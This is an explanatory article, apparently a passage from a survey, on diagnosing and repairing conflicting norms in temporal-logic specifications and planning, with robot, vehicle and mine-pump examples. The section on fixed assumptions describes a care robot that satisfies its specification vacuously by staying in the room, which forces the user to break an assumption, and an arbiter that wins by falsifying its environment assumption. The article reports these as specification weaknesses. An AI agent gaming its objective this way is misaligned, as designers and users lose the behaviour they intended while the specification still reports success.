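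An owner could get the same result for the door and the lights by writing two separate rules, since G (a ∧ b) means the same as G a and G b together. Rules that use F can't be split this way. "At some point, open the door while sweeping" is F (¬doorShut ∧ sweeping), and splitting it would allow the robot to open the door on Monday and sweep on Tuesday. A syntax-tree core can drop the sweeping condition from this rule without splitting it.

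The finer cores can also change which repair looks sensible. Schuppan uses an example about a system that grants requests:

1. G (req → (X gnt ∧ XX gnt ∧ XXX gnt)): a request leads to a grant at each of the next three steps.
2. G (gnt → X ¬gnt): there are never two grants in a row.
3. G (cancel → X (¬gnt U go)): after a cancellation, there are no grants until a "go" signal.
4. F req: at some point there is a request.

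The only minimal conflict among whole rules consists of rules 1, 2 and 4. A designer can't resolve it by dropping the last of the three grants in rule 1. Schuppan's program returns a core without that grant, because the first two already come in a row. A second core contains the second and third grants but not the first. Both cores contain the second grant, so dropping only that one ends the conflict and leaves two grants with a gap between them.

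### When a rule matters

A rule that applies at all times may conflict with another rule at only one of them. "Always p" conflicts with "not p two steps from now" only because it requires p at step 2. Schuppan (2013), in *Enhancing Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL with Information on Temporal Relevance*, writes the set of times relevant to the conflict under each operator in a core.

The set of times at which a rule matters to a conflict can be infinite. Suppose a shop opens every other day, starting on day 0, and has a rule to keep the lights on every day. The owner then adds a rule that the lights must be off on one of the open days, without saying which. The first lighting rule matters to this conflict only on days 0, 2, 4 and so on. The sets in Schuppan's method are always finite unions of regular patterns like this, each with a starting point and a period, so a program can write down even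 the infinite ones.

Knowing when rules conflict can help someone reading an explanation decide what to do next. If a ban on noise conflicts with the other rules only at step 2, an exception for that step is enough. If it conflicts at every step, the owner has to give up the ban or a rule it conflicts with.

### Reading a conflict off a proof

Deletion has to call the solver again for each part of a formula. Schuppan runs it once and gets the core from its proof. The solver uses temporal resolution, a method that Michael Fisher introduced in 1991. It first translates the formula into three kinds of clause:

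- initial clauses, which apply only to the first moment;
- global clauses, which apply at every moment and can also mention the next one;
- eventuality clauses, which at every moment require that some condition holds or that a given literal becomes true sooner or later.

For the robot that never gets to tidy, the translation adds a new proposition, "start", which is true at the first moment. The proof then goes like this:

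| Step | Clause | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | translation of F tidy |
| 2 | G (¬start ∨ F tidy) | translation of F tidy |
| 3 | G (¬waiting ∨ ¬tidy) | the ban on tidying |
| 4 | G waiting | the fact about the shop |
| 5 | G ¬tidy | 3 and 4 |
| 6 | G (¬start ∨ tidy) | 2 and 5, by loop search |
| 7 | G ¬start | 5 and 6 |
| 8 | contradiction | 1 and 7 |

Most steps use ordinary resolution, which combines a clause containing a literal with a clause containing its negation and keeps the rest of both. The solver applies this rule until it produces no new clauses, a process called saturation. Here saturation stops at step 5 because clause 2 requires only that the robot tidy later.

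The solver handles the promise "tidy later" by loop search, looking for global clauses that together keep "tidy" false forever once some condition holds. Clause 5 keeps it false from any moment onwards, so postponing the task never helps, and the solver can replace "tidy later" with "tidy now". Ordinary resolution then finishes the proof.

While it works, the program records which clauses produced which others. It then traces back from the contradiction and keeps only the clauses that contributed to it. Finally, it translates these clauses back into the user's formula, because they can refer to "start", which the user's rules do not mention.

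The relevant times come from the same record. Some steps of a proof apply a clause about the present to the next moment. The program counts these steps along every route from the contradiction back to a part of the formula to find the times at which the proof used that part. Loops in the record produce the repeating patterns.

These results depend on which proof the solver finds. If "always p" is combined with bans on p at steps 1 and 2, either ban alone creates a conflict, so one proof may mark step 1 as relevant and another step 2. A proof can also use more than the conflict requires. Schuppan accepts this because extracting the information takes little extra computation once the solver has a proof, and slower methods that guarantee minimality can start from the smaller formula.

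### Conflicts that the logic creates

Whether rules conflict can depend on the logic they are written in. In LTL, "always, next p" (G X p) is easy to satisfy, since p only has to hold at every step after the first. In LTLf, no trace satisfies it. The usual "next" operator is strong, meaning that X p requires a next state in which p holds, and the last state of a finite trace has no next state.

Fionda and colleagues give an example from a hospital ward. Each patient must get at least one bedside check by a nurse and at least one update of the health record by a doctor. Every check must be followed immediately by an update, and every update by a check. Nurse and doctor can alternate forever on an infinite trace, but on a finite one the last check or update lacks the follow-up it requires. The three rules form a single minimal conflict. Splitting the rules along their syntax tree gives two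 conflicts, one in which a nurse's check starts the cycle and one in which a doctor's update does.

It isn't obvious whether the ward has a real problem. Patients do go home, and the staff can never stop under the protocol as written. But if the protocol is meant to apply only while the patient is there, the conflict comes from the translation into LTLf. LTLf also has a weak "next", which is automatically true in the last state, and using it in the two follow-up rules makes them satisfiable.

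Weak "next" isn't a safe default either. The shopping robot's deadline was X leftStore ∨ XX leftStore ∨ XXX leftStore. With a weak "next", a robot that does nothing would meet this deadline, because its trace has only one state. So the designer has to choose between weak and strong "next" for each rule, and anyone who gets a surprising conflict should check this choice before giving up a norm.

### Deadlines and quantities

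Counting steps with X is clumsy for a deadline of 90 seconds, and LTL can't directly express speed or distance. Signal temporal logic (STL) has both time intervals and inequalities. For example, G₍₆,₁₀₎ (x > 0.2) requires x to stay above 0.2 from time 6 to time 10.

In *Diagnosis and Repair for Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Ghosh, Sadigh and colleagues (2016) diagnose STL rules for controllers of cars and aircraft power systems. Their program translates the rules and the equations of motion into numerical constraints that apply at regularly spaced times. When no solution exists, standard optimisation software can return a minimal set of conflicting constraints, called an irreducibly inconsistent system or irreducible infeasible set. The program then traces each constraint in that set back to the inequality and the times it came from.

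In their example, two cars approach a crossing at right angles, each starting from rest one metre away. The other car accelerates at 2 m/s². The controlled car has two rules:

- Its acceleration must stay between 1.5 and 2.5 m/s².
- The two cars must never both be within half a metre of the crossing.

These rules conflict because, after one second, the other car is at the crossing and the controlled car cannot be more than 0.25 metres away from it. By then, the controlled car has travelled between 0.75 and 1.25 metres, depending on its acceleration.

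The program suggests a repair by loosening the numbers in the rules by the smallest total amount. Here it shrinks the forbidden zone from 0.5 to 0.24 metres on the controlled car's side of the crossing, and from 0.5 to 0.43 metres on the far side for the other car. The user can instead protect the zone and let the program lower the acceleration limit from 1.5 to 0.68 m/s², so that the controlled car hangs back. The program chooses the first repair by default because 0.26 + 0.07 is less than 0.82, but comparing these totals means little because the first is in metres and the second in metres per second squared.

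Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the cars will not collide after the first repair and that the original zone was too strict, but the program checks the cars' positions only every 0.2 seconds. At its lowest permitted acceleration, the controlled car is just outside the smaller zone at 1.0 seconds, and the other car has just left it at 1.2 seconds. At 1.1 seconds, between the two checks, both are inside it and only about 23 centimetres apart. A translation can therefore hide a conflict as well as create one. The repair that lowers the acceleration limit is therefore much safer.

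A minimal set of constraints also doesn't guarantee a minimal set of rules. Suppose a shop has three rules:

- A: be quiet from ten to eleven.
- B: vacuum at ten, and again an hour after any delivery.
- C: accept a delivery at ten.

One minimal set of constraints consists of quiet at eleven, vacuuming an hour after a delivery, and the delivery at ten. Translating these constraints back into rules gives A, B and C, but A and B already conflict at ten, so C is unnecessary. A program can remove C by running deletion on the rules after the translation.

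### Tracing triggers and deadlines

Many practical rules have the form "when this happens, do that within so many minutes". *Diagnosis via Proofs of Unsatisfiability for First-Order Logic with Relational Objects* (Feng, Marsso and Chechik, 2024) represents each event as an object with attributes such as its time. A rule can then refer to all events of some kind, or require that at least one exists, without a preset limit on how many events there are or how late they happen.

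They illustrate their proofs with people and robots standing along a line. A person and a robot match if their positions add up to zero. Every person must have a matching robot, and every robot must stand to the right of the rightmost person. These rules conflict with the assumption that the rightmost person's position is greater than zero. The printed proof has ten small steps, which come down to four:

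1. Call the rightmost person h. By assumption, h > 0.
2. Apply "every person has a matching robot" to h and call that robot r. So r = −h.
3. Apply "every robot stands to the right of h" to r. So r > h.
4. By arithmetic, h > 0, r = −h and r > h cannot all be true.

The proof applies the general rules only to the two named individuals. The resulting statements follow from the rules, so if the statements are contradictory, the rules are too, however many people and robots there are.

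The program then works backwards from step 4. The contradiction depends on three facts, each from a particular part of the original formula. Nothing in the chain uses the condition that h stands at least as far right as every other person, so the program replaces that condition with TRUE. The conflict therefore arises for any person at a positive position who has all the robots on their right.

Applied to rules with deadlines, this shows which triggers, responses and time limits matter. Suppose a shop robot has two rules:

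- When a customer asks for help, go to them within 2 minutes and log the visit within 10.
- When the battery runs low, do not go to any customer for 5 minutes.

A customer asks for help just as the battery runs low, at time 0. The first rule requires a visit at some time t ≤ 2. Applying the second rule to that visit gives t > 5, which contradicts t ≤ 2. Working backwards from the contradiction, the program would mark both triggers, the visit and the limits of 2 and 5 minutes, but not the duty to log the visit. The owner can see that either the time allowed for a response must be more than 5 minutes or the ban must be less than 2. A conflict made of whole rules would also contain both rules, but the owner would have to work out which numbers matter.

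A written proof also lets the owner confirm that the rules conflict without having to trust the solver, which sometimes has bugs. Feng and colleagues use a separate procedure to check each step that the contradiction depends on. As with Schuppan's cores, a different proof might mark different parts of the rules, and the marked parts are not guaranteed to be minimal. Feng and colleagues built the method mainly for social, legal and ethical rules.

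### Explaining a single trace

Sometimes a person already has a record of what an agent did and wants to know why it breaks the rules. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) answers this question for rules written in that logic, LTLf. It splits the record, called a trace, into observations, each recording whether one proposition was true at one moment. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of observations such that every trace of the same length that shares them also breaks the rules. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of observations that, if changed, would make the trace comply.

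Their example is a delivery robot that must eventually make a delivery after every request and must charge immediately after its battery runs low. Its trace has two moments, 0 and 1. There is a request at both, the robot never delivers or charges, and the battery is low at moment 1. This trace has three sufficient reasons:

- The battery is low at moment 1, so there is no later moment at which to charge.
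- There is a request at moment 1 and no delivery then.
- There is a request at moment 0 and no delivery at either moment.

A change has to affect all three. The smallest contrastive explanation is the low battery at moment 1 together with the missing delivery at moment 1. Sufficient reasons and contrastive explanations are minimal hitting sets of each other, just as minimal conflicts and minimal correction sets are. Fionda and colleagues can therefore use MARCO to list both, keeping the formula fixed and using the observations in place of norms.

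They tested this on 3,422 traces from six logs of real processes, including sepsis treatment. The task was to explain why each trace complied with or violated rules that a program had learned from the logs. With a 10-second computing limit, they could list every explanation for about 30 per cent of the traces. Depending on the log, the median sufficient reason for those traces contained four to six observations, and the median contrastive explanation contained 12 to 20. One sufficient reason is short enough to read, but the median number per trace ranged from 12 to 177.

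The method explains individual traces, but not why a set of rules is unsatisfiable. If no trace can satisfy the rules, every trace fails whatever happens in it, so the only sufficient reason is the empty set. There is also no contrastive explanation, because no change to the trace would make it satisfy the rules. Fionda and colleagues left out 45 such cases.

The method also ignores what the agent could have done. If the shopping robot steals the item, one contrastive explanation is that "bought" was false in the final state. Making it true would satisfy the ban on shoplifting, but the explanation omits that the item cost 20 and the purse held only 10.

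## Conflicts that arise from what others may do

A care robot looks after the curtain in a user's bedroom. It has two norms:

1. Whenever the user asks, the curtain is open at the next step: G (ask → X open).
2. The curtain is never open while the user is undressed: G (undressed → ¬open).

If the user never asks, the robot can keep both norms by leaving the curtain shut all day. But if the user asks at step 0 and is undressed at step 1, norm 1 requires an open curtain at step 1 and norm 2 requires a closed one. The norms are therefore satisfiable but unrealizable, and a program that looked only for one compliant trace would report no conflict.

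### The curtain game

Realizability concerns a game between an agent and its environment, here the robot and the user. At each step, the user first chooses whether "ask" and "undressed" are true. The robot sees this and then chooses whether "open" is true. The robot wins if the resulting infinite trace satisfies its norms. A strategy gives the robot a reply to every history of the game, and the norms are realizable if some strategy wins whatever the user does.

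The order of moves matters. A robot can keep the curtain open exactly when the user is dressed if it sees the user before it moves, but not if it has to move first.

If u₀, u₁, … are the user's moves and r₀, r₁, … are the robot's replies, the two tests differ in their quantifiers:

Satisfiable: ∃u₀ ∃r₀ ∃u₁ ∃r₁ … the norms hold

Realizable: ∀u₀ ∃r₀ ∀u₁ ∃r₁ … the norms hold

A specification can also be unrealizable even though every sequence of requests has a compliant response, because the robot must act without knowing future requests. For example, G (open ↔ X ask) requires the robot to open the curtain exactly one step before each request.

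The curtain norms become realizable if the person is never undressed one step after a request, G (ask → X ¬undressed). The robot can then open the curtain one step after each request and keep it shut the rest of the time. A statement like this about the environment is called an assumption, and the whole specification takes the form "if the assumptions hold, the norms hold".

### Why assumptions stay fixed

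In *Unsynthesizable Cores*, Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014) define a minimal core for specifications of this form as a set of norms that the agent cannot guarantee under the given assumptions, although it could guarantee any smaller part of the set. Without the assumption about undressing, the two curtain norms form such a core. The robot can keep norm 1 alone by always leaving the curtain open, and norm 2 alone by always leaving it shut.

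A strategy that satisfies a set of norms also satisfies every subset, so removing norms never makes a realizable specification unrealizable. Because of this monotonicity, deletion, QuickXplain and MARCO all work with a realizability test in place of a satisfiability test.

Removing an assumption, unlike removing a norm, gives the environment more moves, which can only make the game harder for the agent. If a program put the assumption about undressing on the same list as the two norms, deleting an item could make a realizable list unrealizable, and monotonicity would be lost. Raman and Kress-Gazit therefore hold the assumptions fixed and look for the fault among the norms. The core will consist of norms even if the real fault is a missing assumption.

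Adding an assumption has its own risk, because "if the assumptions hold, the norms hold" is true whenever an assumption is false. Once the environment has violated an assumption, a controller may do anything (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026, *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*). If the user does undress straight after asking, the specification allows the robot to leave the curtain open for the rest of the day.

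An agent may be able to satisfy its specification without doing its job by making an assumption false. Suppose the robot must open the curtain again and again, but never while the user is undressed. The designer assumes that an undressed user eventually gets dressed, and that the user never gets dressed while the robot is in the room. Once the user has undressed, the robot can stay in the room. The user must then either get dressed with the robot there, which breaks the second assumption, or stay undressed, which breaks the first. Either way, the robot meets its specification even if it never opens the curtain again.

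Georgescu and colleagues use a stricter definition of realizability that blocks some of these empty wins. It requires the agent to obey its step-by-step rules for as long as the environment has obeyed its own, so the agent cannot win by breaking such a rule now and forcing the environment to break one later. The robot that stays in the bedroom still wins, because staying there breaks none of its step-by-step rules.

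### GR(1)

Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL specification is realizable is 2EXPTIME-complete. In the worst case, the time needed grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a specification of length n. Most of the work on unrealizable cores therefore uses a fragment of LTL called GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", which Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar introduced in 2006. It allows three kinds of formula, for the environment's assumptions and the agent's norms alike:

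- initial conditions, which describe the first step;
- safety rules of the form G A, where A concerns only the present step and the next one;
- goals of the form G F B, which require B to hold again and again.

Both curtain norms are safety rules. "Every request is eventually granted" also fits once the designer adds a proposition that records whether a request is outstanding. A norm to eventually stop moving for good, F G ¬moving, does not fit.

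According to Raman and Kress-Gazit, one realizability check takes O((m·n·Σ)³) time, where m is the number of environment goals, n the number of agent goals and Σ the number of states. The time is polynomial in the number of states, but each extra proposition doubles that number. The curtain game has three propositions and so eight states, while a game with 20 has about a million.

### How the environment wins

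If a GR(1) specification is unrealizable, the environment has a winning strategy of its own, called a counterstrategy. A program can find it by working backwards from the agent's defeats. In the curtain game, the only part of the history that matters is whether the user has just asked:

1. Mark every situation in which the environment has a move that leaves the agent without a permitted reply. "The user has just asked" is one, because the user can undress.
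2. Mark every situation in which the environment has a move after which all permitted replies lead to a marked situation. "The user has not just asked" is one, because the user can ask, and no position of the curtain undoes the request.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing more to mark. If the game starts in a marked situation, the environment wins, and the moves found along the way are the counterstrategy.

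Here the counterstrategy is to ask and then undress. Raman and Kress-Gazit call this kind of defeat deadlock, because the agent ends up with no permitted move. In the other kind, livelock, the agent can keep moving forever but never reaches one of its goals. To find a livelock, the program starts with every situation where the goal is unmet and discards those from which the agent can guarantee reaching it. The environment must also satisfy the recurring assumptions about its behavior while it traps the agent, so the full GR(1) algorithm nests calculations of both kinds.

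The core in the curtain game consists of norms 1 and 2. The counterstrategy shows how the user brings them into conflict, which the core does not, so the owner can judge how likely it is that someone asks for the curtain to be opened and then undresses. The counterstrategy also suggests the missing assumption. But it doesn't identify the conflicting norms. If the robot had 20 more norms about vacuuming and medicine, the counterstrategy could be the same, and the owner would have to work out which norms the user's moves bring into conflict.

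Counterstrategies can also be hard to read, because the environment's next move may depend on what the agent just did. Raman and Kress-Gazit's tool turns the counterstrategy into an interactive game in which a person plays the robot and the program plays the environment. When the person tries a forbidden move, the program computes a core for that single step and displays the rule that forbids it.

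### Extracting a core step by step

Raman and Kress-Gazit's earlier analysis could identify the goal that the robot could not reach, but it highlighted all the safety rules together. Their 2014 methods narrow down the set of highlighted rules and handle tasks that fail in every environment separately from tasks that fail only in some.

Suppose a hospital robot must start in the kitchen, never be in the kitchen and always have its camera on. This task is unsatisfiable, and the program finds the core as follows:

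1. It makes a separate copy of each proposition for each time step, such as "in the kitchen at step 0" and "in the kitchen at step 1".
2. It writes out the initial conditions and the safety rules for the first few steps in terms of these copies.
3. It gives the result to a satisfiability solver. If there is a solution, it adds another step and tries again.
4. If there is no solution, the solver returns a minimal set of conflicting clauses, and the program traces these back to the user's sentences.

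Here the solver fails at once, and the core consists of the first two rules, without the camera.

If the robot can keep moving but can't reach a goal, the program adds the requirement that the goal holds at the last step. In another example, the robot starts in the kitchen and must avoid the west hall but patrol a room it can reach only through that hall. The core should contain the starting point, the ban on the west hall and the goal. But if the program allows too few steps to reach the room by any route, the solver returns only the map of the building, because the distance alone rules out the goal. Raman and Kress-Gazit know of no efficient way to find the smallest sufficient number of steps, and they used 15 in most of their examples.

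This method does not work directly for tasks that are satisfiable but unrealizable, because the solver would choose environment moves that are helpful. Checking every possible sequence of environment moves would take exponentially many formulas, so the program takes the harmful moves from the counterstrategy instead.

Suppose a robot starts in room r5 of a corridor. If it senses a person, one rule says it must not be in r5, and another says it must stay where it is. A third rule requires its camera to stay on. The counterstrategy is for a person to appear. The program combines the robot's current state, the fact that a person appears at the next step, and the safety rules for that step. The solver finds that the first two rules conflict and excludes the camera rule from the conflicting set.

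A less artificial example has the same structure. A robot carries hazardous items to the porch and drops them there. It may be on the porch only while carrying something, so it has to leave after dropping an item. It must also stay with any person it meets. If a person appears when the robot has to leave, it can neither stay nor leave without breaking a rule. The core leaves out most of the rules in the task, and removing any one rule from the core makes the rest of the core realizable.

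The method does not guarantee this in general, because it takes the robot's present state as given and can miss a norm that brought the robot there. Suppose the first robot starts in the room next to r5, and another norm requires it to enter r5 whenever a bell rings, and the bell never rings while a person is there. The solver would return only the two norms about people. But a robot with just those two norms could stay out of r5 forever, so the true core must include the norm about the bell. If the counterstrategy contains several deadlocks, the program combines their cores, and the resulting set can be much larger than a minimal one.

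For livelock, the program first checks whether the environment can win with one fixed sequence of moves, called a countertrace. In Raman and Kress-Gazit's example, a robot must get from one end of a corridor to the other but may not enter r5 while it senses a person. If it always senses a person, it can never leave the first four rooms. The program fixes that input for every step, requires the robot to be at the far end at the last step, and uses the solver to find a core.

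The number of steps matters here too. With eight or fewer steps, the solver returns only the map, and with nine or more it also returns the ban on entering r5. Raman and Kress-Gazit suggest setting the number of steps to the greatest distance between two states in the counterstrategy. That distance is three in this example, because the robot never gets past the fourth room, so the solver would return only the map, which is useless as an explanation.

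If the environment has to react to the robot, the program keeps the unreachable goal and runs deletion on the safety rules, with realizability as the test. In the example, a robot on the deck of a house must visit the porch. It must avoid the kitchen if it senses a person and the living room if it senses a fire. The environment can keep the robot from the porch by alternating between the person and the fire. Deletion returns the goal and these two rules, and leaves out a rule unrelated to the route.

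Raman and Kress-Gazit prove that deletion gives a minimal core, but their proof assumes that a single goal causes the conflict. Suppose a robot starts in a hall between an east room and a west room, must visit both rooms again and again, and may never return to the hall once it has left. It can achieve either goal alone but not both, so the core contains both goals and the ban on returning to the hall. A program that keeps only one goal can't find this core, but running deletion over the goals as well as the rules would find it.

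Each realizability check is expensive, so later algorithms such as QuickCore and Punch try to reduce the number of checks.

### Moves that win whatever the agent does

A countertrace is easier to follow than a branching counterstrategy, so it makes sense to look for one first. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) does this for shields, the software that supervises agents that have learned their behaviour by trial and error. A shield replaces any action that would violate a safety specification, and engineers can build one only if that specification is realizable.

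Their specifications can include numbers. In one example, the environment chooses a whole number x at each step and the shield replies with a whole number y. If x is below 2, the next y must be above 1. If x is at least 2, y must be below x at the same step. The environment wins by playing 1 and then 2, because no whole number is above 1 and below 2. As in the curtain game, the environment's second move makes it impossible to fulfil the obligation created by its first.

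To find such moves, the program takes k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and asks a solver whether the following is true:

∃x₀ … xₖ₋₁ ∀y₀ … yₖ₋₁ ¬(the specification holds for the first k steps)

It ignores any requirement that applies after the last step. With k = 1, the environment can't win because the obligation to play above 1 applies only at the next step. With k = 2, the solver returns 1 and 2.

Rodríguez and colleagues call this an unconditional explanation. It is strong because the formula covers every possible sequence of replies from the environment. The agent would lose even if it knew all the replies in advance.

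Some unrealizable specifications have no unconditional explanation. Suppose the care robot has three different norms:

- One step after the user rings, change the curtain from open to shut or from shut to open.
- Keep it shut while the user is undressed.
- Keep it open while the user is reading.

Assume that the user never reads undressed, and never rings while reading or undressed. A robot that knew the user's plans could always satisfy every norm, because when the user first rings it could choose the curtain position that would end up right later. But a user who watches the curtain can make the robot violate a norm in two steps, the first of which is to ring. If the curtain is open, the robot has to shut it, so the user starts reading. If the curtain is shut, the robot has to open it, so the user undresses.

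To find conditional explanations like this one, the program alternates the quantifiers (∃x₀ ∀y₀ ∃x₁ ∀y₁ and so on), so that each environment move can depend on the agent's earlier replies. Rodríguez and colleagues prove that this search finds an explanation for every unrealizable safety specification if k is large enough. The unconditional search has no such guarantee, so a specification may be unrealizable even when that search finds nothing.

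The conditional search is much slower than the unconditional one. Rodríguez and colleagues tested both on eight industrial specifications, each in two versions. Their faster method first spends a few seconds translating the numerical conditions into true-or-false ones. After that, a search over ten steps took at most 0.03 seconds if it was unconditional and between six minutes and an hour and a half if it was conditional. Half of the conditional searches over 20 steps did not produce a result.

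The shortest explanation can be more complex than a longer one. In another example from Rodríguez and colleagues, the environment can win in two steps by watching the agent or in four steps without watching. They leave open which explanation is better, and they did not test either kind on people.

The two kinds of explanation can lead to different repairs. In one example, a drone has to avoid an obstacle in the wind. The unconditional explanation showed that the wind was too strong for any manoeuvre to help. In the conditional explanation, the wind pushed the drone one way and then, after the drone had recovered, the other way. This showed that the specification allowed the wind to reverse from one step to the next, which is unrealistic. An engineer could add an assumption to rule that out.

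These explanations show what the environment does, but not which norms conflict. A program could find those norms by treating the environment's moves as background facts and running deletion on the norms. The remaining set would be unrealizable, since the environment can always make those moves. It might not be a minimal unrealizable core, because other moves could defeat a smaller set of norms.

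### Explaining one run of an existing system

A designer may have to deploy a robot even though no strategy satisfies all its norms. Suppose the care robot ranks preserving the user's modesty above following requests, so it keeps the curtain shut when the two norms clash. The user asks the robot to open the curtain, undresses, and then complains that the curtain is still shut and wants to know which events led to this.

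Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026) answer this with sufficient reasons in *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*. Unlike in Fionda and colleagues' work on single traces, a sufficient reason here is any set of inputs, minimal or not, that guarantees the outcome given how the system works. For the care robot, the request at step 0 and the undressing at step 1 form a minimal sufficient reason for the violation of norm 1.

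Frenkel and Rutman Moshe's example is a biased arbiter, a component that controls two users' access to a shared resource. The arbiter never grants user 2 access once user 1 has made a request. If both users make requests at every step, a minimal sufficient reason why user 2 never gets access is that user 1 made a request at step 0. An explanation based on the trace alone would have to list the missing grant at every step.

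On infinite traces, there may be no minimal reason. The same arbiter grants access to user 1 infinitely often if user 1 makes infinitely many requests. Any infinite set of those requests is a sufficient reason, and it is still sufficient after removing any one request, so no set is minimal. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe solve this by also allowing properties as reasons. In this example, the property is "user 1 makes requests infinitely often". They prove that there is always exactly one weakest property of the inputs that guarantees the outcome, but LTL cannot always express it. For example, LTL cannot express "the input is on at every even step".

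They also study contrastive explanations, which are the nearest traces of the system without the outcome. Each one must change at least one event in every minimal sufficient reason. The two kinds of explanation fully determine each other on finite traces, but not on infinite ones, because an infinite trace may have no minimal sets to compare.

The method explains why this particular robot left the curtain shut, but showing that every other robot would also have broken a norm still requires an unrealizable core or a counterstrategy.

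### Weakening a norm instead of deleting it

Once we know from a core which norms clash, the simplest repair is to delete one. Georgescu and colleagues show how much can be lost this way, using a standard example about a pump in a coal mine. The pump must be on whenever the water is high, and off whenever there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The designers assumed that high water and methane never occur together, but in the example they do.

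Without that assumption, the two norms form a minimal unrealizable core, and each norm alone is a minimal correction set. Deleting the norm about methane produces a controller that always pumps, while deleting the norm about water produces one that never does. Choosing between these repairs requires knowing that an explosion in a mine is worse than a flood, which can't be established by logic alone. Both repairs also discard more than necessary, since it would be enough to weaken the norm about water to "if the water is high and there is no methane, the pump is on".

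Georgescu and colleagues' program searches for such changes. It can weaken a rule in three ways:

- add a condition to the "if" part;
- add an alternative to the "then" part;
- replace "now" with "eventually".

The second would also repair the curtain norms. "Whenever the user asks, the curtain is open at the next step or the user is undressed" is compatible with norm 2 and still gets the curtain opened most of the time.

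The program starts with an observed trace that violates an assumption and weakens the assumption until it allows the trace. If the specification is then unrealizable, the program extracts an example of play from a counterstrategy and weakens the norms until they allow that play too. It repeats this until the specification is realizable. On the mine pump, it went through 4,571 candidate specifications, so for now the method is better suited to preparing repairs in advance than to repairing a running system.

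Georgescu and colleagues compared this with deletion on five case studies. In all five, the program found a specification that they rank above the ones that deletion produced, and it kept all the original norms by weakening only assumptions. But a weakened assumption can hide a conflict. One of their case studies is an arbiter that must eventually grant each request for a shared data bus, but may not grant anything while the bus is locked. The original assumption was that the bus is never locked. They discuss two weaker assumptions that would each make the specification realizable again:

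- The bus is unlocked again and again. The arbiter can then wait for the next opportunity, which is a real solution.
- Whenever the arbiter grants access, the bus is unlocked. This is logically equivalent to the arbiter's own norm. If the bus stays locked while a request is waiting, the arbiter cannot keep all its norms, so it can win only by granting access anyway and making the assumption false.

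The result for the mine pump has the same weakness. When the water is high and there is methane, the pump breaks one of its two norms whether it is on or off. So a specification that keeps both norms unchanged can be met on such a run only if its assumptions are false there, and then it requires nothing of the pump. The weaker norm about water, by contrast, keeps the pump off in this situation, which the designers had failed to foresee.

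## Why no compliant plan exists in a particular situation

The shopping robot has no opponent, and its owner knows the price, the contents of the purse and what each action does. The owner wants to know why this robot couldn't keep all five norms in this shop. Answering that means holding the background facts fixed and finding the sets of norms that no single plan satisfies.

In oversubscription planning, an agent has more goals than it can achieve. Every plan must achieve the hard goals and stay within a limit on total cost, but it may leave out soft goals. In *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020) look for minimal conflicts among the soft goals, which can be norms. They call these conflicts minimal unsolvable goal subsets.

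In one example, a truck with 13 units of fuel has three packages to deliver to different places. It can deliver any two but not all three, so the three deliveries form the only minimal conflict. With 16 units of fuel, the truck can deliver all three, so there is no conflict.

Eifler and colleagues read each minimal conflict as a statement about every possible plan. They define a plan property as anything that is true or false of a plan, and one property entails another if every plan with the first also has the second. The robot's money conflict gives several entailments. For example, every plan that brings the item home without theft uses the emergency money, and every plan that brings it home without using that money involves theft.

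Earlier systems answered "Why didn't you do this?" by producing one alternative plan and comparing it with the original. But the two plans may differ in ways unrelated to the question. Suppose the owner asks why the robot came home with nothing, and the alternative plan is to help a customer and then pay with the emergency money. The owner can't tell whether helping the customer was necessary. A dependency avoids this problem because it includes only what all the alternatives have in common.

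### Turning norms into goals

A planner's goals usually describe the final state, but a norm such as "never leave with an unpaid item" concerns the whole trace. Eifler, Steinmetz and colleagues, in *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, therefore compile norms written in LTLf into goals:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads the trace one state at a time. For norm 2, it needs two states, "kept" and "broken". It starts in "kept" and moves to "broken" for good if the robot is ever outside with an unpaid item.
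2. Add the automaton's state to the planning task as an extra variable, and update it after each of the robot's actions.
3. Add a goal that is true at the end of the plan only if the automaton has accepted the trace.

The planner must also be able to continue after a plan breaks a norm, because the plan may still satisfy the others. Eifler and colleagues allow this by giving the automaton a state to enter once the norm can no longer be satisfied.

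The extra variables also record the robot's progress on each norm, so a program can run the same test from the middle of a trip. This is where situational conflicts arise in SLEEC, a language for social, legal and ethical rules.

One of their examples has five properties of a delivery plan, including "load package 1 only once", "truck 1 avoids the road between L1 and L2" and "deliver package 1 before package 2". These three form a minimal conflict. If a user asks why package 1 isn't delivered before package 2, the answer is that this would require loading package 1 more than once or sending truck 1 down that road.

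### Searching the subsets

The first programs from Eifler and colleagues call a planner on one set of goals after another. "Systematic weakening" starts with all the goals and, like Steen's procedure, removes one at a time from every set that fails. "Systematic strengthening" starts with none and adds one at a time to every set that succeeds. Weakening works better when the agent can achieve most of its goals, because it soon reaches sets that succeed.

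For the robot's norms, plain weakening would test 28 of the 32 subsets, and plain strengthening would test 31. If weakening tests larger sets first and skips every subset of a set that has succeeded, it needs 17 tests, the same number as MARCO.

These planner calls repeat a lot of work because the robot can reach the same states each time. The follow-up by Eifler and colleagues therefore searches the states only once, in one of two ways. The symbolic method builds a compressed description of all reachable states and checks each set of goals against it. The explicit method visits states one by one and lists the largest sets of goals achieved so far. It skips a state if even an optimistic estimate shows that nothing new can be achieved from there.

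The explicit method still has to turn its list into minimal conflicts. The published procedure extends each set on the list by one more goal, in every possible way, and keeps the results that contain no other result. On the robot's norms, this returns all five sets of four norms, none of which is a minimal conflict. A correct method, based on the duality between conflicts and repairs, takes the set of goals missing from each set on the list and computes the minimal hitting sets of these sets of missing goals.

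Eifler and colleagues tested their programs on 1,517 tasks from planning competitions, allowing 30 minutes per task. In the hardest version, the agent's plan could have at most 75 per cent of the cost of the best known plan for all the goals. The best of the first programs found every minimal conflict in 580 tasks, and the explicit method did so in 745. In most task families, the solved tasks averaged fewer than ten minimal conflicts, but in one family, where a robot carries objects between rooms with its grippers, they averaged 156.

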